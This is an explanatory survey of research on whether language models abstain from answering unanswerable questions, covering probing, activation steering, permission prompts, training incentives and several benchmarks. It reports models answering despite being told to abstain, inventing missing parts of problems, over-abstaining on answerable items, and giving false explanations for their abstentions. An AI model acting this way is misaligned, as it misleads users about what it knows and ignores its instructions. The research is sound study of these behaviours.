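A probe trained and tested on the same kind of video was perfect from the first layer, but this proves little because scenes with walls look different from scenes without them. Probes trained on one kind of item and tested on another were more informative. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random unanswerable item above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The twelve scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, with the highest from a probe trained on videos with walls and tested on faulty questions about unpredictable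 scenes. All twelve are somewhat optimistic because each is from the best-scoring of the model's 37 layers.

The researchers then kept only the unanswerable items for which the model had invented an answer. If the probe had only been detecting signs that the model was about to abstain, it should now have failed. The best score fell only from 0.91 to 0.87, and the averages for each type of transfer fell by 0.03 or less. Gemma and another small open model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, gave broadly similar results, although Gemma's scores dropped further. This is the strongest evidence that models encode the distinction without expressing it.

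Information in a hidden state may not affect the reply. A probe could probably read the colour of the wall too, but that wouldn't show that the colour affects whether the model abstains. To test whether the signal affects abstention, Pramono and colleagues used steering, which Itai and colleagues had applied to text questions. They took the average difference in hidden states between unanswerable and answerable items, and added it to the model's hidden states while it answered a different set of items. The table shows how often the models abstained on answerable items before and after steering.

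| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt with permission |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 1% | 11% → 54% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3% → 17% | 25% → 39% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 13% → 50% | 16% → 50% |

Qwen's results match the view closely. Adding the signal made it abstain on about half of the answerable items, but only when the prompt gave permission. The signal in the table comes from hidden states recorded under a plain prompt. A signal recorded with permission worked only slightly better, causing abstention on 60%, so permission does not seem to create the signal. Pramono and colleagues compare permission to a gate on the model's output. They also argue that the plain prompt does more than raise the amount of evidence needed for abstention, because otherwise adding such a strong signal should have made the model abstain at least occasionally.

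The other two models provide weaker evidence for a gate. In LLaVA, the added signal produced just as much abstention without permission as with it, so nothing was blocking the signal. LLaVA's own signal may be too weak most of the time. Gemma falls in between, and its results are compatible with permission lowering the evidence needed to abstain. Pramono and colleagues therefore limit their claim about a gate to Qwen.

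It is also unclear what the signal represents. It might represent missing evidence, or a general tendency to hedge or decline. The broader reading is plausible because Itai and colleagues found that a similar intervention also changed safety refusals. Qwen also seems to have more than one signal, rather than a single internal judgement that a question can't be answered. The signal from videos with walls raised its abstention on the unpredictable scenes from 18% to 90%. The signal from the unpredictable scenes worked well on other videos of that kind, but raised abstention on the wall videos only from 0% to 2%.

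Steering in the opposite direction is better evidence that the model normally uses the signal. With permission in the prompt, subtracting the signal from Qwen's hidden states cut abstention on unanswerable items from 67% to 32%, removing abstentions the model would otherwise have made. A more direct test would copy the hidden state from an unanswerable video into the model's processing of its answerable twin. Pramono and colleagues leave this test to future work.

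The two kinds of evidence are also strongest in different models. Permission worked best on GPT-5 and Gemini models, whose hidden states outside researchers can't inspect, while all the probing and steering was done on small open models. Qwen3-VL-8B, which provides the clearest internal evidence, improved the least with permission of all sixteen models, with *J* rising from 0.27 to 0.30. If its only problem were failing to express its judgement, permission should have helped it much more.

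### Questions the model has already solved

When a model answers an unanswerable question about a video, it may have misunderstood the scene. Kim and Jung avoid this problem by removing the correct option from mathematics questions that the model had reliably solved. Telling Gemini 3.0 Flash to abstain if no option was correct, instead of giving it only the scoring rule, cut its wrong picks from 31% to 9%.

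The size of the drop suggests that Gemini could usually detect the missing answer. But the prompt with only the scoring rule already included explicit permission to abstain, with zero points for doing so, and Gemini still picked wrong options 31% of the time. The improvement came from naming the fault, which also tells the model what to look for. Raising the penalty for a wrong choice from half a point to two points made almost no difference.

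In two replies, GPT-5-mini noticed that no option was correct and answered anyway, although the prompt had told it to abstain in that case. In one, it correctly calculated the sum of a series as about 1.582, noted that the closest remaining option was 1.618, and chose it. In the other, it worked out that the answer to a problem about graphs was 3 and wrote that 3 was not among the choices. It then decided that the question must have meant a related problem whose answer is 6.

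These replies support the claim that a model can make the right judgement and still answer by default. They also show that permission to abstain does not always lead the model to act on that judgement, even when the permission describes the exact fault. GPT-5-mini may have treated the missing option as the test writer's mistake and tried to guess what the writer intended, as students do when an exam question contains an error.

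The effect may depend on the model being able to calculate an answer and compare it with the options. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 42% of the time under the most explicit prompt, compared with 13% in mathematics. The two sets also differ in other ways, including the number of options. Kim and Jung tested the prompts that allow abstention only on questions with the correct option removed, so their results do not show whether those prompts would also make models reject a list that contains the correct answer.

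### Medical questions and robot instructions

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, varied permission and missing information separately. They made four versions of each multiple-choice question, all in the style of medical exams. The question was either complete or missing details needed to answer it, which GPT-4.1-mini had identified and removed. The answer choices either included an abstention option, placed at random among them, or did not.

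Machcha and colleagues counted abstentions and also measured uncertainty. They used the probabilities a model gave to the options to build a shortlist for each question, long enough to include the correct answer at least 90% of the time. A longer shortlist means more uncertainty. Adding the abstention option lengthened the shortlist more than removing the details did in most models, but not in GPT-4.1.

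This result fits poorly with the view that permission only releases a judgement the model already makes. If a model already registers that it lacks information, removing essential details should make it noticeably less certain whether or not it can abstain. Instead, the option to abstain seems to have changed the uncertainty itself. The measure may exaggerate this effect, because the option adds a candidate that can end up on the shortlist. Models generally abstained most often when the option was available and the details were missing, so they still responded to the question's content to some extent.

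The largest increases come from robotics. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested models that plan a robot's actions from an image and an instruction. All 6,069 instructions were flawed. For example, some called for a rubber duck when there was none in the scene, and others called for putting a keyboard inside a cup. When asked what the robot would do, six models abstained on 9% to 39% of the instructions.

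Yeke and colleagues then tested 1,000 of the instructions with an abstention policy added to the prompt. Abstention rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for robots, and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. On their own, these increases look like an even larger release of hidden judgement than the one in TRAPSBench.

However, the policy did much more than give permission. It listed the situations that call for abstaining, such as an object that isn't visible, an instruction that fits several objects, or a request that needs a sense of smell. The researchers used the same categories to write the instructions, so the models had a checklist for the test. In some cases the policy may have given them a rule they had no reason to follow before. If someone asks for "the wooden block" and there are two, picking one up is reasonable unless the robot has been told to ask.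 Without the policy, the six models abstained on only 2.6% of instructions that fitted several objects, compared with 41% of those that named an object missing from the scene.

The test also contains no instructions that the robot should carry out. The 90.8% could therefore come from a planner that detects faulty instructions or from one that now refuses more often in general, as Gemma partly did on TRAPSBench.

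## The view that the permission itself produces the abstention

A second view is that a model abstains because the prompt offers that option, so its abstentions are poor evidence of what it knows. A robot planner that refuses more often in general once its prompt mentions refusing would fit this view.

If permission itself produces the abstention, it should remove right and wrong answers at similar rates, leaving selectivity (*J*) near 0, and the exact wording of the option to abstain should matter little. One of Moon's results fits this view. The models abstained about as often when allowed to reply "I abstain" as when told to say "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. But Moon's totals do not show which answers the models withheld.

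### Nonsense questions and unusual ones

In June 2022, Douglas Hofstadter and David Bender argued in *The Economist* that GPT-3 had no real understanding, because it gave straight answers to absurd questions. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (rictic, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, replied with a version of the "yo be real" prompt from 2020. For each question, rictic flipped a coin to decide whether it would be nonsense or real, and GPT-3 reliably told them apart.

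Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was detecting unusual questions rather than meaningless ones. He also pointed out that people might say "yo be real" to a sensible question that nobody could be expected to answer. Davis (2022) therefore gave GPT-3 three choices: answer the question, say "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but GPT-3 didn't know the answer, or say "yo be real" if the question was pure nonsense. His prompt included an example of each. He published GPT-3's replies to all 25 questions he asked.

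| Reply | Number | Examples of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| "Yo be real" | 4 | Are there as many muses as planets? What was the prophet Amos's pet lobster called? |
| "I don't know" | 14 | Does anyone in Minneapolis play the clarinet? Did Homer quote the Gettysburg Address? |
| An answer | 7 (5 right, 2 wrong) | Does Seoul have more residents than Minnesota has lakes? Did Charlemagne ever drink wine? |

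GPT-3 gave three of its four "yo be real" replies to meaningful questions, including whether any Dutch landscape paintings were within a mile of a hot dog stand. Davis also judged that more than half of the questions it answered with "I don't know" could be answered from general knowledge. He concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable, and noted that his sample was very small.

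Commenters on the LessWrong post found similar errors. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to a sum with long decimals and to a question about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents. Another commenter reran some of the questions with settings that generate 20 drafts and keep the best, and GPT-3 gave more sensible replies. For example, it replied that there was no record of Galileo visiting San Marino. The original sampling settings therefore probably caused some of the errors.

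Davis's results support the view less than they first appear to. When he repeated some of his questions with the LessWrong prompt, which did not suggest "I don't know" as a reply, GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the ones on which it had abstained. Abstaining on the clarinet question, which a person would find easy, counts as over-abstention only if GPT-3 would otherwise have answered correctly. On the questions he repeated, the option to say "I don't know" seems to have prevented only wrong answers.

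### Adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions

A much larger experiment began with the observation that models often reply "Unknown" to problems they could solve. In *WAKENLLM*, first posted in July 2025, Ling, Tang and colleagues tried to use prompts to stop models from giving this reply. The 2026 revision, retitled *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tests whether offering "Unknown" as an option causes models to choose it.

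The revision uses three commercial models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The researchers accessed them through a partner company's servers and say the models performed very differently there than the public versions do.

Each question gives the model some facts and a conclusion to judge. Half of the 1,000 questions come from FLD, a computer-generated set with strange vocabulary, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. All have a definite answer. With one prompt, the model had to judge whether the conclusion was true or false. The other prompt changed this to "true, false, or undetermined" and added "Unknown" to the permitted answers. The FOLIO version used "uncertain" in place of both "undetermined" and "Unknown".

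With the extra option, the models abstained on 34.5% of the questions, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. They abstained more often on FLD (39% to 69%, depending on the model) than on FOLIO (15% to 22%).

One FLD question is whether "Kendra is presidential". Under the true-or-false prompt, GPT-5.4-nano linked five facts into a proof. When "Unknown" was also an option, it identified a fact about a "greenbottle" that the proof required, did not find it in the list, and abstained, although it could have derived that fact from others in the list. Abstaining at that point resembles satisficing by survey respondents.

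However, adding "undetermined" as an option makes the task harder. A true-or-false question implies that the facts settle the matter, so a model that has not found a proof has reason to keep looking. The third option removes that clue, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the added difficulty rather than from the model favoring the option.

### "Cerulean" as an answer

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with a random word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose it almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". The abstention rate changed by 2.5 points on average, and by no more than 6.2 points for any combination of model and dataset. Changing the labels to A, B and C or moving "Unknown" to a different place in the list also had little effect. Ling and colleagues conclude that models respond to the presence of an extra option, whatever it is called.

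The random word is a weaker placebo than it seems, because the model was still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", and the permitted answers were True, False and Cerulean. Cerulean is the only label left for an undetermined conclusion, and a person taking the test would probably use it that way too. A cleaner test would also remove "undetermined" from the instruction, so that "Cerulean" had no meaning.

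The same researchers also found a case in which models rarely abstained even though they could. They added "Unknown" as a fifth option to four-option questions on science, medicine, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of the questions in any set. The questions were not all easy, since the models got only 51% to 73% of the logical reasoning set right without the extra option.

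Giving a model the option to abstain is therefore not enough to make it abstain. A plausible reason for the difference is that "undetermined" is a normal answer when someone asks whether a set of facts proves a conclusion, but an exam question with four options nearly always has a correct one, so "Unknown" is seldom a good choice.

### Whether the models knew the answers they withheld

The main evidence that these abstentions hide knowledge is the 66% accuracy that Ling and colleagues found in their forced second pass.

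Lucky guesses account for some of that. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses between true and false on the rest, then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 66% implies that the models knew about 32% of the answers they had withheld. Before they had the option to abstain, their accuracy on all the questions was about 79%, which implies they knew 58%. The questions they abstained on were therefore harder for them than average.

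Even 32% may be too high, because the second pass gave the model another attempt and let it know that an answer existed. That pass continued the same conversation and told the model to pay more attention, avoid mistakes and treat the question as one it could reason out. Comparing the two original prompts avoids this problem. The table shows average results per 100 questions, calculated from the published figures.

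| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false only | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| With "Unknown" | 59 | 6 | 35 |

The option to abstain removed about 20 right answers and 15 wrong ones. If few answers switched between right and wrong, about 57% of the withheld answers would have been right, not far above guessing. By the same formula, the models knew only about 15% of those answers.

The models withheld about 70% of their wrong answers and 25% of their right ones, so *J* is about 0.45. Using the forced second pass instead gives about 0.37. Part of this selectivity comes from combining an easier dataset with a harder one. But every model's accuracy on the questions it still answered rose on both datasets, so abstention was partly selective within each dataset too.

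Ling and colleagues regard GPT-5.4-nano's results on FLD as the clearest evidence that uncertainty does not explain abstention. The model answered 62% of the questions correctly when it had to answer, but abstained on 69% when it could. However, their own formula suggests that a model with 62% accuracy on two-choice questions guessed on 76% of them, so abstaining on 69% is not excessive. When the model had to answer the questions it had abstained on, it got 52.5% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

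DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows a similar pattern on FLD. Its accuracy of 78% implies that it was guessing on 43% of the questions, and it abstained on 42%. The similar percentages do not prove that it abstained on the same questions it was guessing on, and the formula ignores cases in which a model is confidently wrong. But a general tendency to choose the extra option is not needed to explain either result.

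The researchers also tested questions whose facts leave the conclusion undetermined. The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of these, compared with 34.5% of the questions with a definite answer, so *J* is about 0.51. Under the true-or-false prompt, which doesn't allow abstention, *J* is 0. The "Unknown" option led models to withhold some right answers, but it also let them answer most of the undetermined questions correctly.

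When Ling and colleagues put each abstained question to the model three more times, it chose "Unknown" all three times on about two-thirds of them. If each reply had been an independent draw at the model's usual abstention rate, this would have happened on only 8%. The researchers use this to show that abstention is not random noise. It also means that the particular question, and not just the offer of "Unknown", helps determine whether the model abstains.

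The models' explanations were less reliable. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because the problem was difficult or because the facts were insufficient. Depending on the model and dataset, the models attributed 94.6% to 100% of their abstentions to insufficient facts, although the facts were always sufficient. This explanation was consistent with their choice, since the prompt had defined the third answer as "undetermined". But it would mislead a user, because a model that fails to find a proof should report that failure rather than claim that no proof exists.

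### Reasoning traces and internal layers

If the option to abstain changes only the final answer, a model's written reasoning should often still point to the correct one. Ling and colleagues checked this with a small language classifier that judged whether the reasoning supported the conclusion, contradicted it or did neither. The classifier failed to find the correct answer in 34.4% of the reasoning traces without the option and 37.0% with it. This 2.6-point increase is much smaller than the 19.8-point fall in accuracy, which suggests the reasoning changed less than the answers did.

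The traces that ended in abstention are more relevant, and they show little hidden knowledge. The classifier labeled 40.6% of them as pointing to the correct answer, 37.4% as pointing to the opposite answer and the rest as neutral. The small difference could easily be chance. The classifier is also imprecise, since it missed the correct answer in about a third of the original traces even though the models were wrong on only about a fifth of the questions.

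One of the paper's examples shows that such traces are hard to interpret. A FOLIO question asks whether Jack is an iPhone. The facts imply that he is human, and that he is either a human or a phone, so the expected answer is "false". GPT-5.4-nano wrote that nothing forced Jack to be an iPhone and that he could be a human, then answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues argue that this reasoning refutes the claim and that the model abstained only in its final answer. But Jack could still be a phone if he only *could* be human. The model missed the step showing that he *must* be human, so "Uncertain" follows from the reasoning it wrote.

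The researchers also looked inside Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, using the logit lens. This technique converts the hidden state at each layer into word probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that point. They compared prompts with and without the option "unknown" and measured how much including the option raised the log-probability of that word relative to the other two answers.

The increase came mainly in the last eight of 33 layers. It averaged 13.9 in the instruction-tuned version of the model, which was trained on examples of requests and good replies. It was 4.7 in the base model, which lacks this training, and 0.6 in a version trained by reinforcement learning instead. Ling and colleagues interpret this as a late override of the model's answer, learned mostly through instruction tuning.

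Much of the increase would probably occur without any override. The first prompt allowed only "proved" or "disproved", while the second named "unknown" as an answer and explained when to choose it. A model that follows instructions should give "unknown" a much higher probability under the second prompt, whether or not it abstains. To show an override, the researchers would need to find the correct answer in the middle layers and see it disappear later. They acknowledge not testing this directly.

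### Instruction tuning and model size

Ling and colleagues provide more direct evidence about where the tendency comes from by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of four sizes of Gemma, Google's family of open models. In the two smallest, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and abstention on questions with a definite answer. On FLD, abstention rose by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points for each point of accuracy gained.

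They suggest that the training examples don't clearly distinguish abstaining because a question has no answer from abstaining because a problem is too hard. Raters see the same "Unknown" in both cases and may reward both, which would teach the model that choosing "Unknown" is generally acceptable when a problem is difficult. The paper does not examine the training data, so this remains a hypothesis.

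As the models grew, abstention fell in the tuned versions and rose in the base versions, until the rates were almost equal in the two largest models, of 26 and 31 billion parameters. Ling and colleagues' conclusion that size reduces the problem is therefore only partly true. Because large base models choose "Unknown" about as often as tuned ones, instruction tuning cannot be the only cause.

### Medical questions without a correct option

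If a model tends to abstain whenever it is given the option to abstain, it should do so readily when every other option is wrong. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical questions on 17 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. It replaced the correct answer to each question with an abstention option, worded as "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

The questions came from two exam-style sets and a collection of difficult real cases published by the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The table shows how often models chose "None of the above" on the real cases when they answered without first writing out their reasoning.

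| Wrong options offered | Random choice | Average of 17 models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 37% | 63% |
| 3 | 25% | 26% | 51% |

When all three answer options were wrong, the average model abstained about as often as random choice would. GPT-5.2 did better but still picked a wrong option about half the time. It chose the correct answer in 78.5% of cases when that answer was present, so when it was missing, GPT-5.2 often picked a wrong option on questions it could otherwise have answered. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average abstention rate on the real cases by only 2.4 points.

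Wording also made a large difference. With three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" in about half of the real cases, "I don't know" in 25% and "I need assistance" in 20%. For most of the other models, the three rates fell in the same order. Averaged across all 17 models, the rate for "I need assistance" was below chance on every set of questions.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any extra option is enough to make a model abstain. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, the instruction already defined the third answer, which may be why changing its label had little effect. Guo and colleagues' labels differ in meaning. "None of the above" is true whenever the correct answer is missing, but "I don't know" is false if the model has worked out the diagnosis and noticed that it isn't listed.

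Another explanation, from Guo and colleagues, is that models are less inclined to abstain when the wording gives them less authority. They suspect that training on human ratings has made models answer too readily. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it does not show whether a model had worked out the missing answer before choosing.

In a further test, the researchers offered the models both "None of the above" and "I don't know". They told the models to choose the first if they could confidently rule out every answer and the second if they were unsure. On average, the models chose "I don't know" on only 5% to 9% of the questions in each set and picked a wrong answer on 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

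When "I don't know" became available, only four of the 17 models changed their answers as the researchers expected, moving some choices to it from the other options. Several others, including GPT-5.2, gave more wrong answers on some questions. GPT-5.2's increase on the real cases was only 3 points on a sample of 400, which may be noise. With step-by-step reasoning, the same change to the options reduced its wrong answers by 6 points.

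## The view that training sets the default, and that some models abstain unasked

GPT-5.2 almost never chose "I don't know" in Guo and colleagues' medical test, so permission clearly doesn't affect every model in the same way. A third view is that these differences come from training, which sets how readily a model abstains by default, and that a prompt can only raise or lower that rate. If so, some models abstain only when permitted, but not all do.

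If training sets the default, models with different training should abstain at different rates when the prompt does not mention abstaining. Further training should change a model's rate even when the prompt stays the same. The same permission to abstain should help a model that abstains too rarely but harm one that already abstains often.

### Why training can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that both stages of a language model's training encourage it to make up answers. They report that when asked what PGGB stands for, ChatGPT replied "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

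In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. It learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text. It cannot work out a birthday that the text never mentions, because birthdays follow no pattern. But it has learned what statements about birthdays look like, so it can complete such a statement with a plausible date.

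Kalai and colleagues prove a minimum error rate by using the model as a classifier that sorts valid statements from false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible false statements. Its test is an even mix of valid statements and random errors. For any model,

error rate ≥ 2*m* − *v* − *δ*

Here *m* is the classifier's error rate on the test, and *v* is the number of valid statements divided by *E*. The last term, *δ*, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the classifier accepts and their actual total probability in the text.

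For birthdays, *v* is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier got 20% of the test wrong and *δ* were 0.02, at least about 38% of the model's statements would be false. A related result for a simplified setting gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear in the text many times.

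Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove this pressure, because the proof already allows for such replies. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but it would predict ordinary text badly, and pretraining penalises that. On this account, a model has to learn to admit ignorance mainly in the second stage, when developers train it to be a useful assistant.

Test scoring can discourage models from abstaining. Most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two imaginary models that are identical except that one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses. If both can answer 60 of 100 questions and the second also guesses 10 of the rest correctly, it scores 70 to the first model's 60, despite giving 30 wrong answers.

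Kalai and colleagues reviewed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority score answers as simply right or wrong. Developers use these scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods, so the scoring can favour models that guess even if nobody trains them on the test questions.

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In its standard form, the questions come without instructions on how wrong answers or abstentions will be scored. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead.

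The same conflict appeared when Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way to reduce errors. They had a model answer each SimpleQA question twice and judge whether the answers agreed. If they did, the model gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The method reduced errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

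The argument establishes an incentive to guess, but not how strongly that incentive has affected any particular model. If it were the only influence, every model would guess, and GPT-5-mini often doesn't. Developers also have reasons to reward abstention. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A model's default probably depends on how its developer balanced these aims, which outsiders can rarely observe. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt, which would give the model permission to abstain rather than leave the choice to its default.

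### Unanswerable questions under an ordinary prompt

AbstentionBench, published in June 2025, broadly tests whether models abstain unasked. Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, along with answerable ones. They made some of the unanswerable questions by taking problems from existing mathematics and science tests and deleting everything before the final question. Only a separate experiment, not the main runs, included a prompt about abstaining.

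Averaged across the datasets, Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, abstained on 71% of the unanswerable questions, GPT-4o on 69% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 67%. All 20 models abstained on at least 43%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so models were already abstaining unasked by then.

The rates are far above the 4% that Moon found on trivia questions, probably for two reasons. Moon's questions all had answers, so to abstain, a model had to detect a gap in its own knowledge rather than a fault in the question. Kirichenko and colleagues also define abstention broadly, counting replies such as "Leopards don't have wings" to a question about whether winged leopards fly faster than birds.

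On most datasets, nearly all the abstentions were on unanswerable questions. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified which replies were abstentions, and it matched human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt also included a label, described as possibly wrong, for whether each question called for abstention. That label could still have made the tested models look more selective than they were.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of question. Models almost always abstained on one set of questions about topics such as future events and unsolved problems, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all details of the patient. MediQ is multiple choice, so the options may have suggested that one of them was right. Describing a model as having a single default is therefore a simplification.

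Larger models did not abstain more reliably. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained on 66%, 64% and 68% of the unanswerable questions.

In the separate experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues added a long system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They told the model to say "I don't know" when there was too little evidence, and to ask for clarification when a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a false assumption. Abstention rose in both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant increase in misplaced abstentions. Like Yeke and colleagues' policy for robots, the prompt described the faults in the test questions as well as giving permission to abstain. So even models that already abstained often could abstain more than they did with an ordinary prompt.

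### The effect of further training

Models built from the same pretrained model give a better test of the effect of training than models from different companies, which differ in too many other ways to isolate it. Tülu 3 is a family of models built on Llama 3.1, and its developers released a version after each stage of later training. In the first stage, the model learns from examples of good replies. In the second, it learns from pairs of replies in which one is preferable. In the third, reinforcement learning rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is right.

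The table compares these versions with the pretrained models and Meta's own assistant versions. It shows accuracy on answerable questions and abstention on unanswerable ones.

| Version | 8B accuracy | 8B abstention | 70B accuracy | 70B abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Tülu, after example replies | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Tülu, after preference training | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
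| Tülu, after rewards for checked answers | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |
| Meta's assistant version | 70% | 66% | 74% | 64% |

The 8B results support the view. Meta's version and the final Tülu version started from the same pretrained model. With prompts that did not mention abstaining, Meta's abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions and Tülu's on 51%. At 70B, the two training recipes led to almost the same rate, so different training does not always produce a different default.

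The last Tülu stage most closely matches the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe, since it rewards correct answers. Abstention fell by only one or two points, and the fall is hard to interpret because Tülu's training data included examples from one of the collections in AbstentionBench.

Training data may matter as much as rewards. Most kinds of abstention improved during the first two stages, but abstention on questions with missing context got worse, falling sharply after training on the example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included too few such questions. A model trained on many complete problems with worked answers, and few incomplete ones, would be unlikely to learn to treat a missing detail as a problem.

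Training a model to reason at length had a much larger effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models their developers started from.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B → s1.1 32B | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

Abstention fell by 24 percentage points on average while accuracy rose. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. The models often made up the missing part of a problem and then solved it. Letting s1.1 reason at greater length improved its accuracy, but it abstained just as often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another.

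The models expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers. This fits the first view, that models make judgements they do not report. It also suggests that the gap may arise because training teaches a model to end with a definite answer, regardless of any doubts along the way. Counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions is not a simple fix, because the models also expressed doubt about questions that had answers.

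Two details weaken the case that rewards for correct answers caused the fall. The DeepSeek model learned by imitating a larger reasoning model, so it may have copied a style in which reasoning ends with an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also made each reasoning model stop and reply by inserting the words "Final Answer" after its reasoning. Those words could make a model less likely to say that there is no answer.

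Reasoning does not always reduce abstention. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, close to the rates of the best ordinary models. Changing its reasoning effort had no consistent effect. On the science questions, it abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

### Rejecting nonsense without permission

BullshitBench, a benchmark by Peter Gostev, shows the largest differences between companies' models. Its second version has 100 questions that use real technical terms from software, finance, law, medicine or physics but make no sense. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time until the second half of 2025, when Claude models began to challenge them.

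Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published results from early 2026 on how 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting responded to nonsensical questions. Three models from different companies graded each reply as a clear rejection, a partial challenge or acceptance of the nonsense. Arena does not mention telling the models to challenge such questions, so they appear to have done so unasked. The table shows the share of clear rejections for some of the models.

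| Model | Developer | Clear rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | xAI | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 2% |

General ability does not explain this ranking. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, rejected 13% of the questions, while the smaller Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, rejected 78%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than its predecessor. Anthropic's models improved quickly, from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 91% for Sonnet 4.6. In several model families, turning on extended reasoning reduced the share of clear rejections, much as reasoning training reduced abstention in AbstentionBench.

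Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense. This is a reasonable inference from the pattern of results, but the scores do not show which part of Anthropic's training made the difference or whether Anthropic intended it.

The benchmark also has no sensible questions, so the results cannot show how many good questions Claude Sonnet 4.6 would reject.

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an analysis of 8,000 replies, makes a different criticism, that the benchmark's grading rewards refusing to engage and so mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a style of reply. Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* adds that a model can point out the nonsense, then help the user, and still score no better than one that missed it.

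The objection is fair for a ranking by clear rejections, such as Arena's, but the benchmark also has an average score that gives credit for partial challenges. petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, the benchmark's online repository, lists results for GPT-5.5's chat version, added in May 2026. It clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions and partly challenged another 39. It therefore failed on about two-thirds of the questions if only clear rejections count, but it raised some objection to 73 of them, apparently without permission. The 73 objections are more relevant to whether a model voices doubt unasked, and the 34 clear rejections to whether it abstains.

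Ashita Orbis also reports that a model's score correlates almost perfectly with how often its grades match those of a top scorer, and takes this as a sign that the benchmark rewards one style. However, the correlation follows largely from arithmetic. If the top model clearly rejects 91% of the questions, another model that clearly rejects a share *g* must match its grades on between *g* − 9% and *g* + 9% of them. A model's rate of agreement with the top model will therefore be close to its score, whatever the benchmark measures.

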